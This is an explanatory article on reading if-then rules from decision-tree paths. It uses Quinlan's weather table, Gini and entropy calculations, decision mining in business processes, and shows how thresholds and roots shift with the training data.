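# If-then rules from decision trees and what their conditions reveal

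## Decision trees and the rules read from their paths

A decision tree is a predictive model made of branching questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Computer programs build trees from tables of past cases with known outcomes, and the finished tree predicts the outcomes of new cases, such as whether a patient has a certain disease or whether a chess position is lost. Other methods often predict better, but trees have stayed in use since the 1980s largely because a person with no training in statistics can follow a prediction from the first question to the last.

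Any decision tree can be rewritten as a list of if-then rules, one for each path from the first question to a prediction. People read these rules to check a model before relying on it, or to explain its prediction in a particular case. Judging how much the rules reveal about the model's choices is harder than their plain wording suggests. It depends partly on how the tree was grown.

### The parts of a tree

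In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) describes each case by a fixed set of features, which he calls attributes, such as the humidity on a given morning. The tree assigns each case to one of several classes, which are the outcomes to predict. Each inner node tests one feature and has a branch for each possible answer. Each leaf, the end of a route, is labeled with a class. To classify a case, one starts at the topmost node, the root, and follows the branch that matches the case at each node until reaching a leaf.

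A condition is a test together with one of its answers. For example, answering "yes" to the test "is humidity high?" gives the condition "humidity is high". A path rule consists of the conditions between the root and one leaf, joined by "and" and followed by that leaf's prediction.

Quinlan's example is now standard in teaching. It consists of 14 Saturday mornings, some of them suitable for an unspecified activity, which later versions turned into golf.

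| Case | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Wind | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | calm | no |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | windy | no |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | calm | yes |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | calm | yes |
| 5 | rain | cool | normal | calm | yes |
| 6 | rain | cool | normal | windy | no |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | windy | yes |
| 8 | sunny | mild | high | calm | no |
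| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | calm | yes |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | calm | yes |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | windy | yes |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | windy | yes |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | calm | yes |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | windy | no |

Three outlooks, three temperatures, two levels of humidity and two of wind make 36 possible kinds of morning, and the table lists 14 of them. The purpose of growing a tree from the table is to get predictions for the other 22 as well.

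### How a learning program grows a tree

The program builds the tree by divide and conquer. If all the cases at a node belong to one class, the node becomes a leaf with that class. Otherwise, the program picks a test, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the procedure on each group. If the cases at a node are still mixed when no useful test remains, the node becomes a leaf with the most common class.

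Everything then hangs on how the program picks the test. Most programs measure how mixed the classes are before and after the split and take the test that lowers the mixture most. One common measure is Gini impurity, which the CART method of Breiman and colleagues uses. If $p_k$ is the share of the cases at a node that belong to class $k$, then

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

This is the chance of a wrong label if one draws a case from the node at random and labels it at random in the node's own proportions. It is 0 when all cases agree and, with two classes, at most 0.5. The Gini gain of a test is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of the groups after the split, where each group counts in proportion to its size:

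$$\text{gain} = G(\text{node}) - \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, G(\text{group } i).$$

Quinlan's program ID3 uses information gain instead. It has the same structure, with entropy in the place of $G$:

$$I = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey the class of a case. The whole weather table has nine mornings for play and five against, so its entropy is 0.940 bits.

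Suppose now that every test must have a yes/no answer, so that a feature with three values yields three candidate tests. (Numeric features fit the same scheme: the program sorts the values that occur and tries a threshold between each neighbouring pair.) The impurity at the root is $1 - (9/14)^2 - (5/14)^2 = 0.459$. Four of the 14 mornings are overcast, and all four are good for play, so that group has impurity 0. The other ten divide five against five, with impurity 0.5. The gain of "overcast?" is therefore

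$$0.459 - \left(\tfrac{4}{14}\times 0 + \tfrac{10}{14}\times 0.5\right) = 0.102 .$$

For "humidity high?" the two groups have seven cases each, with impurities of 0.490 and 0.245, and the gain is 0.459 − 0.367 = 0.092. The full list of candidates at the root looks like this:

| Test | Answer yes (play / don't) | Answer no (play / don't) | Gini gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast? | 4 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 0.102 |
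| humidity high? | 3 / 4 | 6 / 1 | 0.092 |
| sunny? | 2 / 3 | 7 / 2 | 0.066 |
| windy? | 3 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 0.031 |
| hot? | 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 0.016 |
| cool? | 3 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 0.009 |
| rain? | 3 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 0.002 |
| mild? | 4 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 0.001 |

"Overcast?" wins, by a small margin. Among the ten remaining mornings "humidity high?" has the largest gain (0.180, ahead of "hot?" with 0.125), and after two more rounds every group is pure. The finished tree has six tests and seven leaves:

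```
overcast?
  yes: play
  no:  humidity high?
         yes: sunny?
                yes: don't play
                no:  windy?
                       yes: don't play
                       no:  play
         no:  windy?
                yes: sunny?
                       yes: play
                       no:  don't play
                no:  play
```

Information gain would select the same tests at every node. At the lowest "sunny?" node, "mild?" would do equally well under either measure, because only cases 6 and 11 reach that node and they differ in both outlook and temperature. The tree above uses "sunny?" there because of a tie-break.

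This way of growing a tree is greedy, meaning that at each node the program takes the best immediate split and never revises it. ID3's forerunner, Hunt's Concept Learning System, looked several levels ahead before choosing a split, which took considerable computation. Quinlan dropped the lookahead to make ID3 faster, and he concedes that it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

The weather tree shows that a greedy program can miss a smaller tree. If the second node tests "sunny?" instead of "humidity high?", followed by humidity on the sunny mornings and wind on the rainy ones, the tree fits all 14 cases with four tests and five leaves. The greedy program misses this tree because "sunny?" has a gain of just 0.020 at that node. The test separates the classes poorly by itself and becomes useful only through the tests that follow it. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard in general, as Izza,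 Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) note in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, so no known method does it efficiently in every instance.

Quinlan uses Occam's razor to argue for small trees. Many trees fit a given table, and of two that fit it equally well, the simpler is more likely to have captured real structure and so to classify unseen cases correctly. Buntine (1987), in *Decision Tree Induction Systems*, puts the same preference in Bayesian terms: tree learners in effect give the simpler of two hypotheses a higher prior probability, and they search greedily for one that the data strongly support.

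### Reading off the rules

Extracting the rules takes one walk through the tree. The procedure below starts at the root with an empty list of conditions.

```
extract(node, conditions):
    if node is a leaf:
        output "if <conditions> then <prediction of node>"
    else:
        for each answer a to the test at node:
            extract(the child reached by a,
                    conditions + "test = a")
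```

The procedure adds one condition to the list for each test on the way down. At each leaf it writes out the list as a rule, then returns to the last node with an unexplored branch. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) prints essentially this algorithm, but its loop overwrites a single variable with the longer list on each pass. Implemented literally, this would give a node's second child the condition meant for the first, so each child needs its own copy of the list, as in the version above.

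Applied to the weather tree, the procedure yields seven path rules:

| Rule | If | Then | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast | play | 3, 7, 12, 13 |
| 2 | not overcast, humidity high, sunny | don't play | 1, 2, 8 |
| 3 | not overcast, humidity high, not sunny, windy | don't play | 14 |
| 4 | not overcast, humidity high, not sunny, calm | play | 4 |
| 5 | not overcast, humidity normal, calm | play | 5, 9, 10 |
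| 6 | not overcast, humidity normal, windy, sunny | play | 11 |
| 7 | not overcast, humidity normal, windy, not sunny | don't play | 6 |

Together the seven rules contain 23 conditions, although the tree has only six tests, because a condition near the root is repeated in the rule for every leaf below it. "Not overcast" appears in six of the seven rules. Some of these conditions are redundant. For example, rule 2 doesn't need its first condition, because a sunny morning cannot be overcast. There are systematic ways to shorten path rules, but the rules here are kept as the tree gives them. Four of the seven rules are each based on a single morning.

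### Why the rules and the tree are the same model

Rules read from a tree's paths and left unchanged are exhaustive, meaning every possible case satisfies at least one rule, and mutually exclusive, meaning no case satisfies more than one. Rule lists from other sources often lack these properties. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, count decision trees among the simplest rule-based classifiers and attribute both properties to them.

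The path rules are exhaustive. Each test has a branch for every answer and the tree is finite, so every case reaches a leaf. A case that reaches a leaf has met every condition on the path to it, so that leaf's path rule applies.

The rules are mutually exclusive because the paths to any two leaves start at the root and split at some node. At that node, the two rules require different answers to the same test, and no case can give both. For example, rules 3 and 7 in the table split at humidity. Both apply to windy mornings that are neither sunny nor overcast, but rule 3 requires high humidity and rule 7 requires normal humidity.

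Exactly one rule therefore applies to any case, and it gives the prediction of the leaf the case would reach in the tree. The rules and the tree make the same predictions for all 36 possible mornings, including the 22 that no one recorded. The rules can be read in any order without changing the result, and no two of them conflict.

The same fact has a compact algebraic form. Liu and Mazumder (2023), in *FIRE*, write the rule of a leaf as a product of indicator functions, each worth 1 if the case meets a condition and 0 if it does not, times the value $v$ of the leaf. A single failed condition turns the whole product into 0. If one adds up the products for all leaves, only one term survives, and the sum is the tree's prediction:

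$$T(x) = \sum_{\text{leaves } l} v_l \prod_{j} \mathbb{1}[x \text{ meets condition } j \text{ of leaf } l].$$

With 1 for "play" and 0 for "don't play", this reproduces the weather tree. It also covers trees that predict a number, where $v_l$ is usually the average outcome of the training cases at the leaf. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles via Integer Programming*, define a tree directly as the set of its leaf rules. They keep the conditions of each rule in path order. The order doesn't affect whether an "and" statement is true, but it records which test came first.

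The argument depends on assumptions that actual software sometimes violates. Izza and colleagues explicitly assume that every case fits exactly one path and that every path fits at least one case. They point to published trees that break this assumption. Some contain paths with contradictory conditions, which no case can satisfy, and a well-known example has dead ends, where a possible case fits no path. The impossible paths don't affect the predictions, and a simple algorithm removes them.

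Dead ends are more serious, and the original ID3 could produce something close to them. When a test had three or more branches and no training case followed one of them, the program put a "null" leaf there, which left any later case on that branch unclassified. Quinlan suggests the better solution of giving such a leaf the most frequent class of the node above. A split into two groups that each contain training cases, as in the weather tree, avoids the problem.

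A case with a missing value may have no single path through the tree, as when the tree tests the wind and no one recorded it that morning. Quinlan sends fractions of such a case down every branch, in proportion to the number of training cases on each, and adds up the fractions for each class. The path rules do not contain those proportions, so they are equivalent to the tree only for cases with a known answer to every test on their path.

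### Why expert-system builders wanted rules

There was a practical reason to write out the rules in the 1980s, even though they contain nothing beyond the tree. Expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, ran on explicit if-then rules called production rules, which engineers drew out of specialists in long interviews. Quinlan puts the typical yield at a few rules per person per day, while a complex task could need hundreds or thousands. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the bottleneck. Learning from examples offered a possible way around it.

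Quinlan reports that experts often recognised little in decision trees built for their own field. The trees could be large. For one chess problem, in which 1.4 million positions reduced to 715 distinct descriptions, a correct tree had about 150 nodes. Arbab and Michie (1985), in *Generating Rules from Examples*, responded with an algorithm for more linear trees, which they considered easier to understand. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, turned trees into small sets of production rules, the form that expert systems already used. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, presented a system that induces simple, comprehensible rules for the same purpose.

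### The same mornings with a three-way branch

The seven rules above owe a good deal to the demand for yes/no tests. Quinlan's ID3 gives a feature one branch per value. On this footing outlook has an information gain of 0.246 bits at the root, against 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. The program divides the mornings by outlook into three groups. The overcast group is pure at once, and one further test is enough for each of the others. Five rules come out:

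- if overcast, play;
- if sunny and humidity high, don't play;
- if sunny and humidity normal, play;
- if rain and windy, don't play;
- if rain and calm, play.

That makes nine conditions instead of 23. The University of Regina's *Factors Affecting Golf* gives temperature and humidity as numbers, and Quinlan's later program C4.5 still grows a tree of the same shape from this data, with "humidity above 75" in place of "humidity high".

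Three-way branching has a drawback, because information gain favours features with many values. Finer groups look purer even when the extra fineness is meaningless. Quinlan's extreme example is a feature with so many random values that no two cases share one. It would be chosen for the root but would predict nothing. His correction divides the gain by the information in the feature's value itself. On the weather table, this narrows outlook's lead over humidity to about 0.156 against 0.151.

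Another program, ASSISTANT, removed the bias by allowing only tests with two outcomes. According to Quinlan, the resulting trees were smaller and classified better, but people found them less intelligible. This finding does not apply directly to the weather tree, because a test in ASSISTANT could separate any group of values from the rest, while each test in the weather tree separates a single value. The weather tree still loses clarity, without becoming smaller.

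The two weather trees give the same prediction for all 36 possible mornings. The five rules from one tree show that the prediction on rainy mornings depends only on wind. In the seven rules from the other tree, every rule that can apply to a rainy morning mentions humidity, so someone who reads only those seven could reasonably conclude that the model takes humidity into account when it rains.

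## What makes a rule's condition a decision

The rules for rainy mornings include a needless humidity condition because the learning program placed the humidity test above the wind tests. Whether such a condition records a decision depends on what "decision" means. Writers on trees use the word for at least three events: a program selects a test during training, a case follows one branch during classification, and a person or machine chooses what to do.

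### Selecting a test, following a branch, choosing an action

The program that grew the weather tree narrowly chose "overcast?" for the root from eight candidates. Without case 3 in the table, it would have chosen humidity. It made this choice once, before the tree classified any new morning, using a criterion that a person picked. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, point out that the best tree depends on its intended use. It might be the smallest tree that fits the table perfectly, or the one with the lowest error rate on new cases.

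One criterion for choosing a tree is the length of the message needed to send the classes. A sender and a receiver both have the weather table, but the receiver's copy lacks the last column, which holds the classes. Sending the 14 classes directly takes 14 bits. The sender can instead describe a tree and then list the mornings it misclassifies, and the best tree is the one that makes this combined message shortest. A program that follows this criterion may choose a smaller tree than one that splits until every group is pure, so the same table can yield rules with different conditions.

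Classification involves no such selection, because the tree and the case together allow only one route. For case 14, a rainy, humid and windy morning, the program looks up the outlook, finds that it isn't overcast and moves on to humidity. Quinlan and Rivest call the inner nodes of a finished tree "decision nodes", although each one only specifies a test.

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, also draws trees, but it separates decision nodes from chance nodes. At a decision node an agent picks the branch. At a chance node events outside the agent's control determine it, and each branch has a probability. The end points carry payoffs. Suppose a golfer values a good round at 10 points, a spoiled trip at −20 and a morning at home at 0, and knows only that 9 of 14 past mornings were suitable:

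```
go to the course?                  (decision node)
  yes: is the morning suitable?    (chance node)
         yes, probability 9/14:  +10
         no,  probability 5/14:  -20
  no:  0
```

Going has an expected value of (9 × 10 − 5 × 20)/14, or about −0.7. The golfer does better by staying at home, even though most mornings are suitable. If $p$ is the probability of a suitable morning, going is better than staying at home only when $10p - 20(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 2/3$.

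The tests in the weather tree resemble the chance node in this drawing. The weather determines the answer to "overcast?", and nobody chooses it. Unlike a chance node, the test needs no probabilities, because the program already has the answer when it applies the test. The tree contains no options for anyone to choose from and assigns no values to outcomes.

The word "play" on a leaf can obscure this. Quinlan's original label was P, for a morning suitable for the activity, which is a description. He also mentions medical trees whose classes could be either diseases or therapies. Even a leaf that names a therapy leads to treatment only if a doctor or a hospital's software acts on it, and in that case somebody has decided to follow the tree. Measuring a feature can also be a choice, as when a doctor decides whether to order a blood test, though the doctor doesn't choose the result. Hunt's Concept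 Learning System counted the cost of measuring a feature along with the cost of a wrong classification.

### The parts of an explicit choice point

A test can be a point where the prediction could have gone another way, even if nobody chooses the test. Such a point is explicit if it has a named test, a defined set of answers, a continuation for each answer, a record of the answer given, and a causal role in producing the output. The table shows which of these hold for the "sunny?" test on the humid branch, which case 14 passes through, and which hold for rule 3 on its own ("if not overcast, humidity high, not sunny and windy, then don't play").

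| Requirement | Tree, with a trace of case 14 | Rule 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | sunny? | recoverable from "not sunny" |
| Set of answers | yes, no | only "no" appears |
| Continuations | yes: don't play; no: test the wind | only for "no", and only if it is windy |
| Record of the answer | no | available if one knows that rule 3 applied |
| Causal role | the answer sent the case to "windy?" | depends on which model made the prediction |

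A drawing of the tree shows the test, its possible answers and what follows each answer. To have a record of the route each case took, either the program must store that route, or someone must keep the data and the tree so that they can run the case again.

A test's causal role depends on what would happen if the test were different. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) treats an explanation as a hypothesis about part of a model, together with evidence for it. That evidence can include ablation (removing the part and observing what changes) and perturbation (varying the part). Suppose someone removes "sunny?" from the humid branch of the weather tree, so that every humid morning without overcast goes straight to the wind test. Cases 1 and 8, both sunny and calm, switch from "don't play" to "play", so the test contributes to the output.

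For an ordinary decision tree, Merry and colleagues accept the path as evidence. Rules drawn from one model to accompany another's predictions lack this support, because their conditions may fit a prediction without having produced it. Merry and colleagues also point out that such evidence concerns only the model's behaviour, so a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

### What a detached rule leaves out

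Rule 2 is "if not overcast, humidity high and sunny, then don't play". In the tree, a "no" to "sunny?" leads to the wind test. The rule leaves out that branch, so by itself it gives no prediction for a morning without sun. It doesn't imply that a humid morning is fine for play as long as it isn't sunny. Case 14 is humid and rainy, and the tree still predicts "don't play" because of the wind.

In business process analysis, a case satisfies a rule vacuously if the rule's condition never occurs in it. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (Norouzifar and van der Aalst, 2025) uses constraints with an activation condition and a target condition. One example requires a particular activity to come immediately after another. Cases in which the triggering activity never occurs are recorded as vacuously satisfying the constraint, separately from cases that satisfy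 or violate it. Rule 2 is vacuously satisfied on 11 of the 14 mornings. No morning in the table contradicts it, but only three meet its condition and so test it.

The missing continuation is still in the full set of seven rules, where rules 3 and 4 begin with the same two conditions as rule 2 and then have "not sunny". A reader can't see it when a system displays only one rule to explain a prediction. Sorting the conditions alphabetically also makes it harder to find, because the rules no longer visibly begin the same way.

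A decision list restores an "else":

```
if sunny and humidity high:   don't play
else if rain and windy:       don't play
else:                         play
```

These three lines give the same predictions as the weather tree for all 36 possible mornings. The last line is a default rule, so every morning gets a prediction. But the meaning of a line can now depend on the lines above it. "Play" applies only to mornings that match neither of the two rules above it, so the reader has to keep both in mind.

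The choice points are also coarser than in the tree, because each one tests whether a whole rule applies. If the first rule fails, the program moves to the second line, whether the rule failed because the weather wasn't sunny or because the humidity was normal.

### Tests without an answer

Missing data need a separate branch. A program may evaluate "humidity high?" by comparing the recorded value with the word "high". An empty field doesn't match, so the program treats it as normal humidity. On a sunny, calm morning with no reading, the program predicts "play", although the tree would predict "don't play" if the humidity were high. On a rainy morning, the missing reading doesn't affect the prediction, because both humidity branches then depend only on the wind.

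Quinlan and Rivest don't cover missing values and refer to Quinlan's earlier advice, which includes dividing a case with a missing value among the branches. A designer could also have the program stop and request the value, or add "unknown" as a third answer with its own branch. These policies can lead to different predictions for the same morning. The words "humidity high" don't specify which policy the program follows, so a complete statement of the test has to include it.

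Outdated values cause a less visible error. De Leoni and Mannhardt's *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* describes a bank that verifies each loan request, and does so again after each renegotiation. If staff skip a verification, the record still contains the result from the previous round. A program that analyses the bank's choices could then attribute the next step to a verification that never took place in that round. To prevent this, analysts can align each recorded case with the expected order of steps and enter a null where a skipped step should have supplied a value.

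### Executed, sufficient and pivotal tests

Even with a complete record, the tests on a path don't all matter in the same way. Case 11 is a sunny, mild and windy morning with normal humidity. The program applies four tests to it and predicts "play", so all four are executed tests. A test is pivotal for a case if changing its answer alone would change the prediction.

| Test | Answer for case 11 | Prediction after the opposite answer | Pivotal? |
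|---|---|---|---|
| overcast? | no | play | no |
| humidity high? | no | don't play | yes |
| windy? | yes | play | no |
| sunny? | yes | don't play | yes |

The wind test is on the path, and its answer determines where the case goes next. A calm morning with normal humidity goes straight to "play", whereas a windy one first has to pass "sunny?". Case 11 passes that test, so it would get the same prediction with or without wind. Someone who reads "windy" in rule 6 could easily think that wind makes the model more likely to predict "play".

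Sufficiency is a different property. A set of conditions is sufficient if every morning that meets all of them gets the same prediction, whatever its other features. Finding the smallest sufficient sets is a separate problem. For example, Case 13 is overcast, hot and calm, with normal humidity. The program applies one test to it, and "overcast" alone is sufficient for the prediction "play".

Yet the prediction didn't depend on that test. If the morning had been sunny or rainy, with everything else unchanged, the tree would still have reached "play" through rule 5, because normal humidity and calm air are also enough. "The model predicted play because it was overcast" accurately describes the path through the tree, but it is false if it means that the model would have predicted something else in other weather.

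Rule 1 covers four training cases, and they differ in exactly this respect:

| Case | Humidity and wind | Prediction if sunny instead | Prediction if rainy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | high, calm | don't play | play |
| 7 | normal, windy | play | don't play |
| 12 | high, windy | don't play | don't play |
| 13 | normal, calm | play | play |

For case 12, the overcast sky is pivotal whether sun or rain replaces it. For cases 3 and 7, whether it is pivotal depends on which of the two replaces it. This problem arises whenever several tests in a tree concern the same feature, so anyone who reports that a test is pivotal should state the alternative.

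Rule 5, "if not overcast, humidity normal and calm, then play", covers case 5, which is rainy, and case 9, which is sunny. Only the wind test is pivotal for case 5, and only the humidity test is pivotal for case 9. Which test is pivotal depends on whether it is sunny, which rule 5 doesn't mention, so readers can't tell from the rule alone.

### Decision mining

In business processes, the branches of a tree can correspond to choices that people actually made. Companies log the steps of each insurance claim or loan request, and decision mining searches these logs for the circumstances under which a case went one way or the other. *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, by Rozinat and van der Aalst, starts from a process model in the form of a Petri net, a diagram in which arcs connect places to transitions, which stand for activities. A token in a place marks how far a case has come, and an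 activity takes the token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. A decision point is a place with several outgoing arcs, where only one of several possible activities can take the token.

Their example is an insurance company that registers a claim and then carries out either a full check or a simpler check of the policy. Suppose that the company's written rule requires a full check for normal policies and amounts above 500, as in their example, and that the log contains these six claims:

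| Claim | Policy | Amount | Next activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 300 | policy check |
| 2 | normal | 450 | policy check |
| 3 | normal | 700 | full check |
| 4 | normal | 1,200 | full check |
| 5 | premium | 400 | policy check |
| 6 | premium | 900 | policy check |

The class is the next activity. The features are the data logged before the decision point, so Rozinat and van der Aalst include the amount and policy type here but exclude the result of the later evaluation. With thresholds halfway between neighbouring amounts, "amount above 575?" has the largest Gini gain at the root, 0.222, compared with 0.111 for policy type. Three claims are above the threshold, and policy type separates them perfectly by next activity.

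The paths give one rule for the full check, which is that the amount is above 575 and the policy is normal. Two paths lead to the policy check. Rozinat and van der Aalst join such paths with "or", which here simplifies to "the amount is at most 575 or the policy is premium". These two expressions become the guards on the outgoing arcs. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs* (Kuijpers, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) defines a guard as an additional condition that must hold before an activity can take place.

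The log records which activities happened, and the analyst has to infer which branch a case took. Some activities leave no entry, so the program looks for later activities that belong to only one branch. If the branches merge before any such entry appears, Rozinat and van der Aalst's method leaves that branch out of the analysis. Loops also complicate the analysis, because one claim may pass the same decision point several times and supply a training example each time.

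Kuijpers and colleagues also learn from steps that could have happened but didn't. In their workshop example, a job is waiting and a worker is free, but the work doesn't start. The most valuable waiting job is worth 118, and a job worth 855 has just arrived. Their program replays the log to find every moment when work could have started, marks whether it did, and fits a tree to the resulting table.

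The guard in this example allows the work to start only if the arriving job is worth at most 1.5 times the best waiting one. The three printed observations would fit any factor from about 0.94 to 7.2, and according to the paper, an accurate guard takes many more. The program reliably recovered the patterns built into artificial logs. This check is possible on real logs only if someone knows the rule that people followed.

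Sometimes there is no such rule to find. In de Leoni and Mannhardt's loan process, nothing in the log determines whether a request goes to renegotiation. Staff may also respond to circumstances that no one records. In *Decision Mining Revisited*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues allow guards to overlap in these situations. According to de Leoni and Mannhardt, the program fits one tree, collects the cases that each leaf gets wrong, and fits further trees to those. It then joins the new rules to the old ones with "or". The guards still narrow the options, but two activities may now be open to the same case, leaving a member of staff to choose between them. Path rules from a single tree never allow this overlap.

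### When a guard describes and when it governs

The mined threshold of 575 fits all six claims as well as the company's own threshold of 500, but the two give different results for a claim of 540 on a normal policy. An employee who follows the written rule carries out a full check, whereas the guard predicts a policy check. As long as the guard only describes past behaviour, an analyst can notice and correct this error.

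Suppose that the company installs the guard in its workflow software. The software sends the claim for 540 to the policy check, and later logs match the guard perfectly because the software followed it. The guard's wording is the same as before, but it now governs future cases because the software evaluates it before each step and blocks the other activity. Simulation is a limited case of this. Rozinat and van der Aalst's program can export the enriched model to simulation software, where the guards would direct only simulated claims.

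At some decision points, nobody makes a decision. Rozinat and van der Aalst also discuss a survey in which either the participant's answer arrives or a time limit runs out. The rule in this example is that surveys sent by letter, or shortly before Christmas, often miss the limit. For the organisation that runs the survey, this decision point is a chance node. The organisation can choose the time limit, however, and Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest extending it in these cases to save mailing costs.

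That advice assumes that the participants would answer if they had more time, which the association in the log doesn't prove. *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2020) raises the same objection to earlier work, much of which finds correlations between factors and outcomes. The work that does address causes covers whole processes rather than individual cases.

Mined rules can also steer a forecast without governing the process. According to Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma (2026), in *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes*, earlier decision mining served to explain past cases or to explore hypothetical ones. They use it to help neural networks forecast the remaining steps of a case in progress. In their procurement example, many past requisitions went through repeated rejection and revision, so a network may forecast another rejection even when the requisition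 already meets the conditions for approval. At a decision point, their program adjusts the network's probability $\hat p(a)$ for each next activity $a$:

$$\tilde p(a) \propto \hat p(a)\,\bigl(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,z(a)\bigr)^{\beta}.$$

Here $z(a)$ is the probability from a separate decision model, trained on past cases at that decision point. The constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and prevents a weight of zero. The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. It starts at 2 and declines over later steps, which depend more on forecast data. If the network gives rejection a probability of 0.7 and approval 0.3, while the decision model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the corrected probability of approval is about 0.97.

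The correction improved the forecasts of all three networks on three of four logs. The largest gain was on a help-desk log, where one network's similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, rose from 0.64 to 0.87. On a log of hospital patients with sepsis, the forecasts of all three networks got worse, and one network's score fell from 0.33 to 0.13. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma suggest that the decision models for this log relied on patient measurements that the networks forecast poorly.

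Their system also displays a rule to justify a forecast, but that rule doesn't produce the correction. The probabilities $z(a)$ come from CatBoost, a method that combines many trees, and the displayed rules come from a surrogate, a single tree meant to approximate it. On a log of travel expense claims, the forecasts improved even though the case met every condition of the displayed rule in only 17 to 37 percent of the steps the system tried to explain. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma recommend using the single tree for both tasks if interpretability has priority.

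## How firmly the training data fix a condition

The log of six insurance claims doesn't show whether the limit for a full check is 500, as in the company's written rule, or 575, as in the mined guard, because it contains no claim between 450 and 700. Every limit in that gap divides the six claims in the same way and so has the same Gini gain. The program takes the middle of the gap by convention, so adding one normal policy with a claim of 540 and a full check would lower the mined limit to 495.

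### Thresholds and false precision

C4.5 instead lowers the midpoint to the nearest value that occurs anywhere in the table. In the golf table with numeric humidity, the sunny mornings that suited play had a humidity of 70, and the other sunny mornings had 85 or more. The midpoint is 77.5, so C4.5 uses 75. The threshold in the condition "humidity above 75" on sunny mornings therefore comes from an overcast morning.

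*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) gives "age < 45.7" as an example of an arbitrary boundary. If the people closest to the boundary in the training data were 43.1 and 48.3 years old, 45.7 is only their midpoint, and 44 or 48 would fit the data just as well, even though the decimal makes 45.7 look like a measurement. Often the outcome also changes gradually with age, so there is no correct threshold.

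Their remedy is a fuzzy condition, which a case can meet to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "young" applies fully up to age 40 and falls steadily to 0 at age 50. Someone aged 45.7 is then young to the degree (50 − 45.7)/10 = 0.43, and one more year lowers this by 0.1 instead of changing the answer from yes to no. The program grows its tree greedily from the terms "low", "medium" and "high", and weights each case by its degree of membership when calculating the Gini impurity.

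On ten datasets, the fuzzy trees had a mean accuracy of 76.9 percent when the terms were positioned by the spread of the training values, and 79.7 percent after a search for better positions. CART reached 81.8 percent and C4.5 reached 83.6 percent. On one artificial dataset, the search alone raised accuracy from 59.9 to 83.7 percent, so the exact position of a boundary still matters a good deal. Someone also has to choose the ages 40 and 50. Because a person can be partly young and partly middle-aged, the rules are no longer mutually exclusive.

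### Features with many possible thresholds

CART chooses the combination of feature and threshold that lowers impurity most. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can favour features with many possible split points, because each additional point is another chance of a large reduction.

The weather table shows how strong the effect can be. If the case number is left in as a feature, it offers 13 thresholds, while humidity offers only one test. The threshold 2.5 separates cases 1 and 2, both unsuitable for play, from the other twelve. Its Gini gain is 0.138, compared with 0.102 for "overcast?", so the root of the tree would test the case number even if the program were restricted to yes/no tests.

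Conditional inference trees (CTree) choose the feature before the split point. At each node, the program tests every feature for a statistical association with the class and calculates a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong if the feature and the class were unrelated. It corrects the p-values for the number of features tested and stops splitting the node if none is small enough. Otherwise, it picks the feature with the smallest p-value and then compares that feature's split points.

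A test of this kind gives the case number a p-value of about 0.39, since its 13 thresholds no longer count as 13 attempts. "Overcast?" has the smallest p-value, about 0.09. With nine candidate features, the correction raises that to 0.80, far above the customary limit of 0.05. The calculation uses a large-sample approximation, which is rough for 14 cases. CTree would therefore make no split and predict "play" every morning. By its standard, the table doesn't support even the first condition in the seven path rules. On larger tables CTree does split, and its thresholds have the same false precision as CART's.

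### Removing one morning

The root of the weather tree depends on case 3, an overcast and humid morning that suited play. Without it, the Gini gain of "overcast?" falls to 0.089, while that of "humidity high?" rises to 0.136. Case 3 isn't special in this respect. Five of the 14 possible deletions change the root:

| Case removed | Gain of "overcast?" | Gain of "humidity high?" | Gain of "sunny?" | New root |
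|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.066 | overcast? |
| 3 or 12 | 0.089 | 0.136 | 0.058 | humidity high? |
| 4 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.058 | humidity high? |
| 6 | 0.084 | 0.162 | 0.107 | humidity high? |
| 14 | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.107 | sunny? |

A change at the root sends different groups of cases to the nodes below, so every later test can change as well. After the removal of case 3, and with two ties broken in favour of "overcast?" and "windy?", the program grows this tree:

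```
humidity high?
  yes: sunny?
         yes: don't play
         no:  overcast?
                yes: play
                no:  windy?
                       yes: don't play
                       no:  play
  no:  windy?
         yes: rain?
                yes: don't play
                no:  play
         no:  play
```

The simplest of the old rules, "if overcast, then play", is not in the new tree, where overcast mornings fall under three different rules. Only two of the seven old rules remain, with their conditions in a different order. Yet the two trees make the same prediction for all 36 possible mornings.

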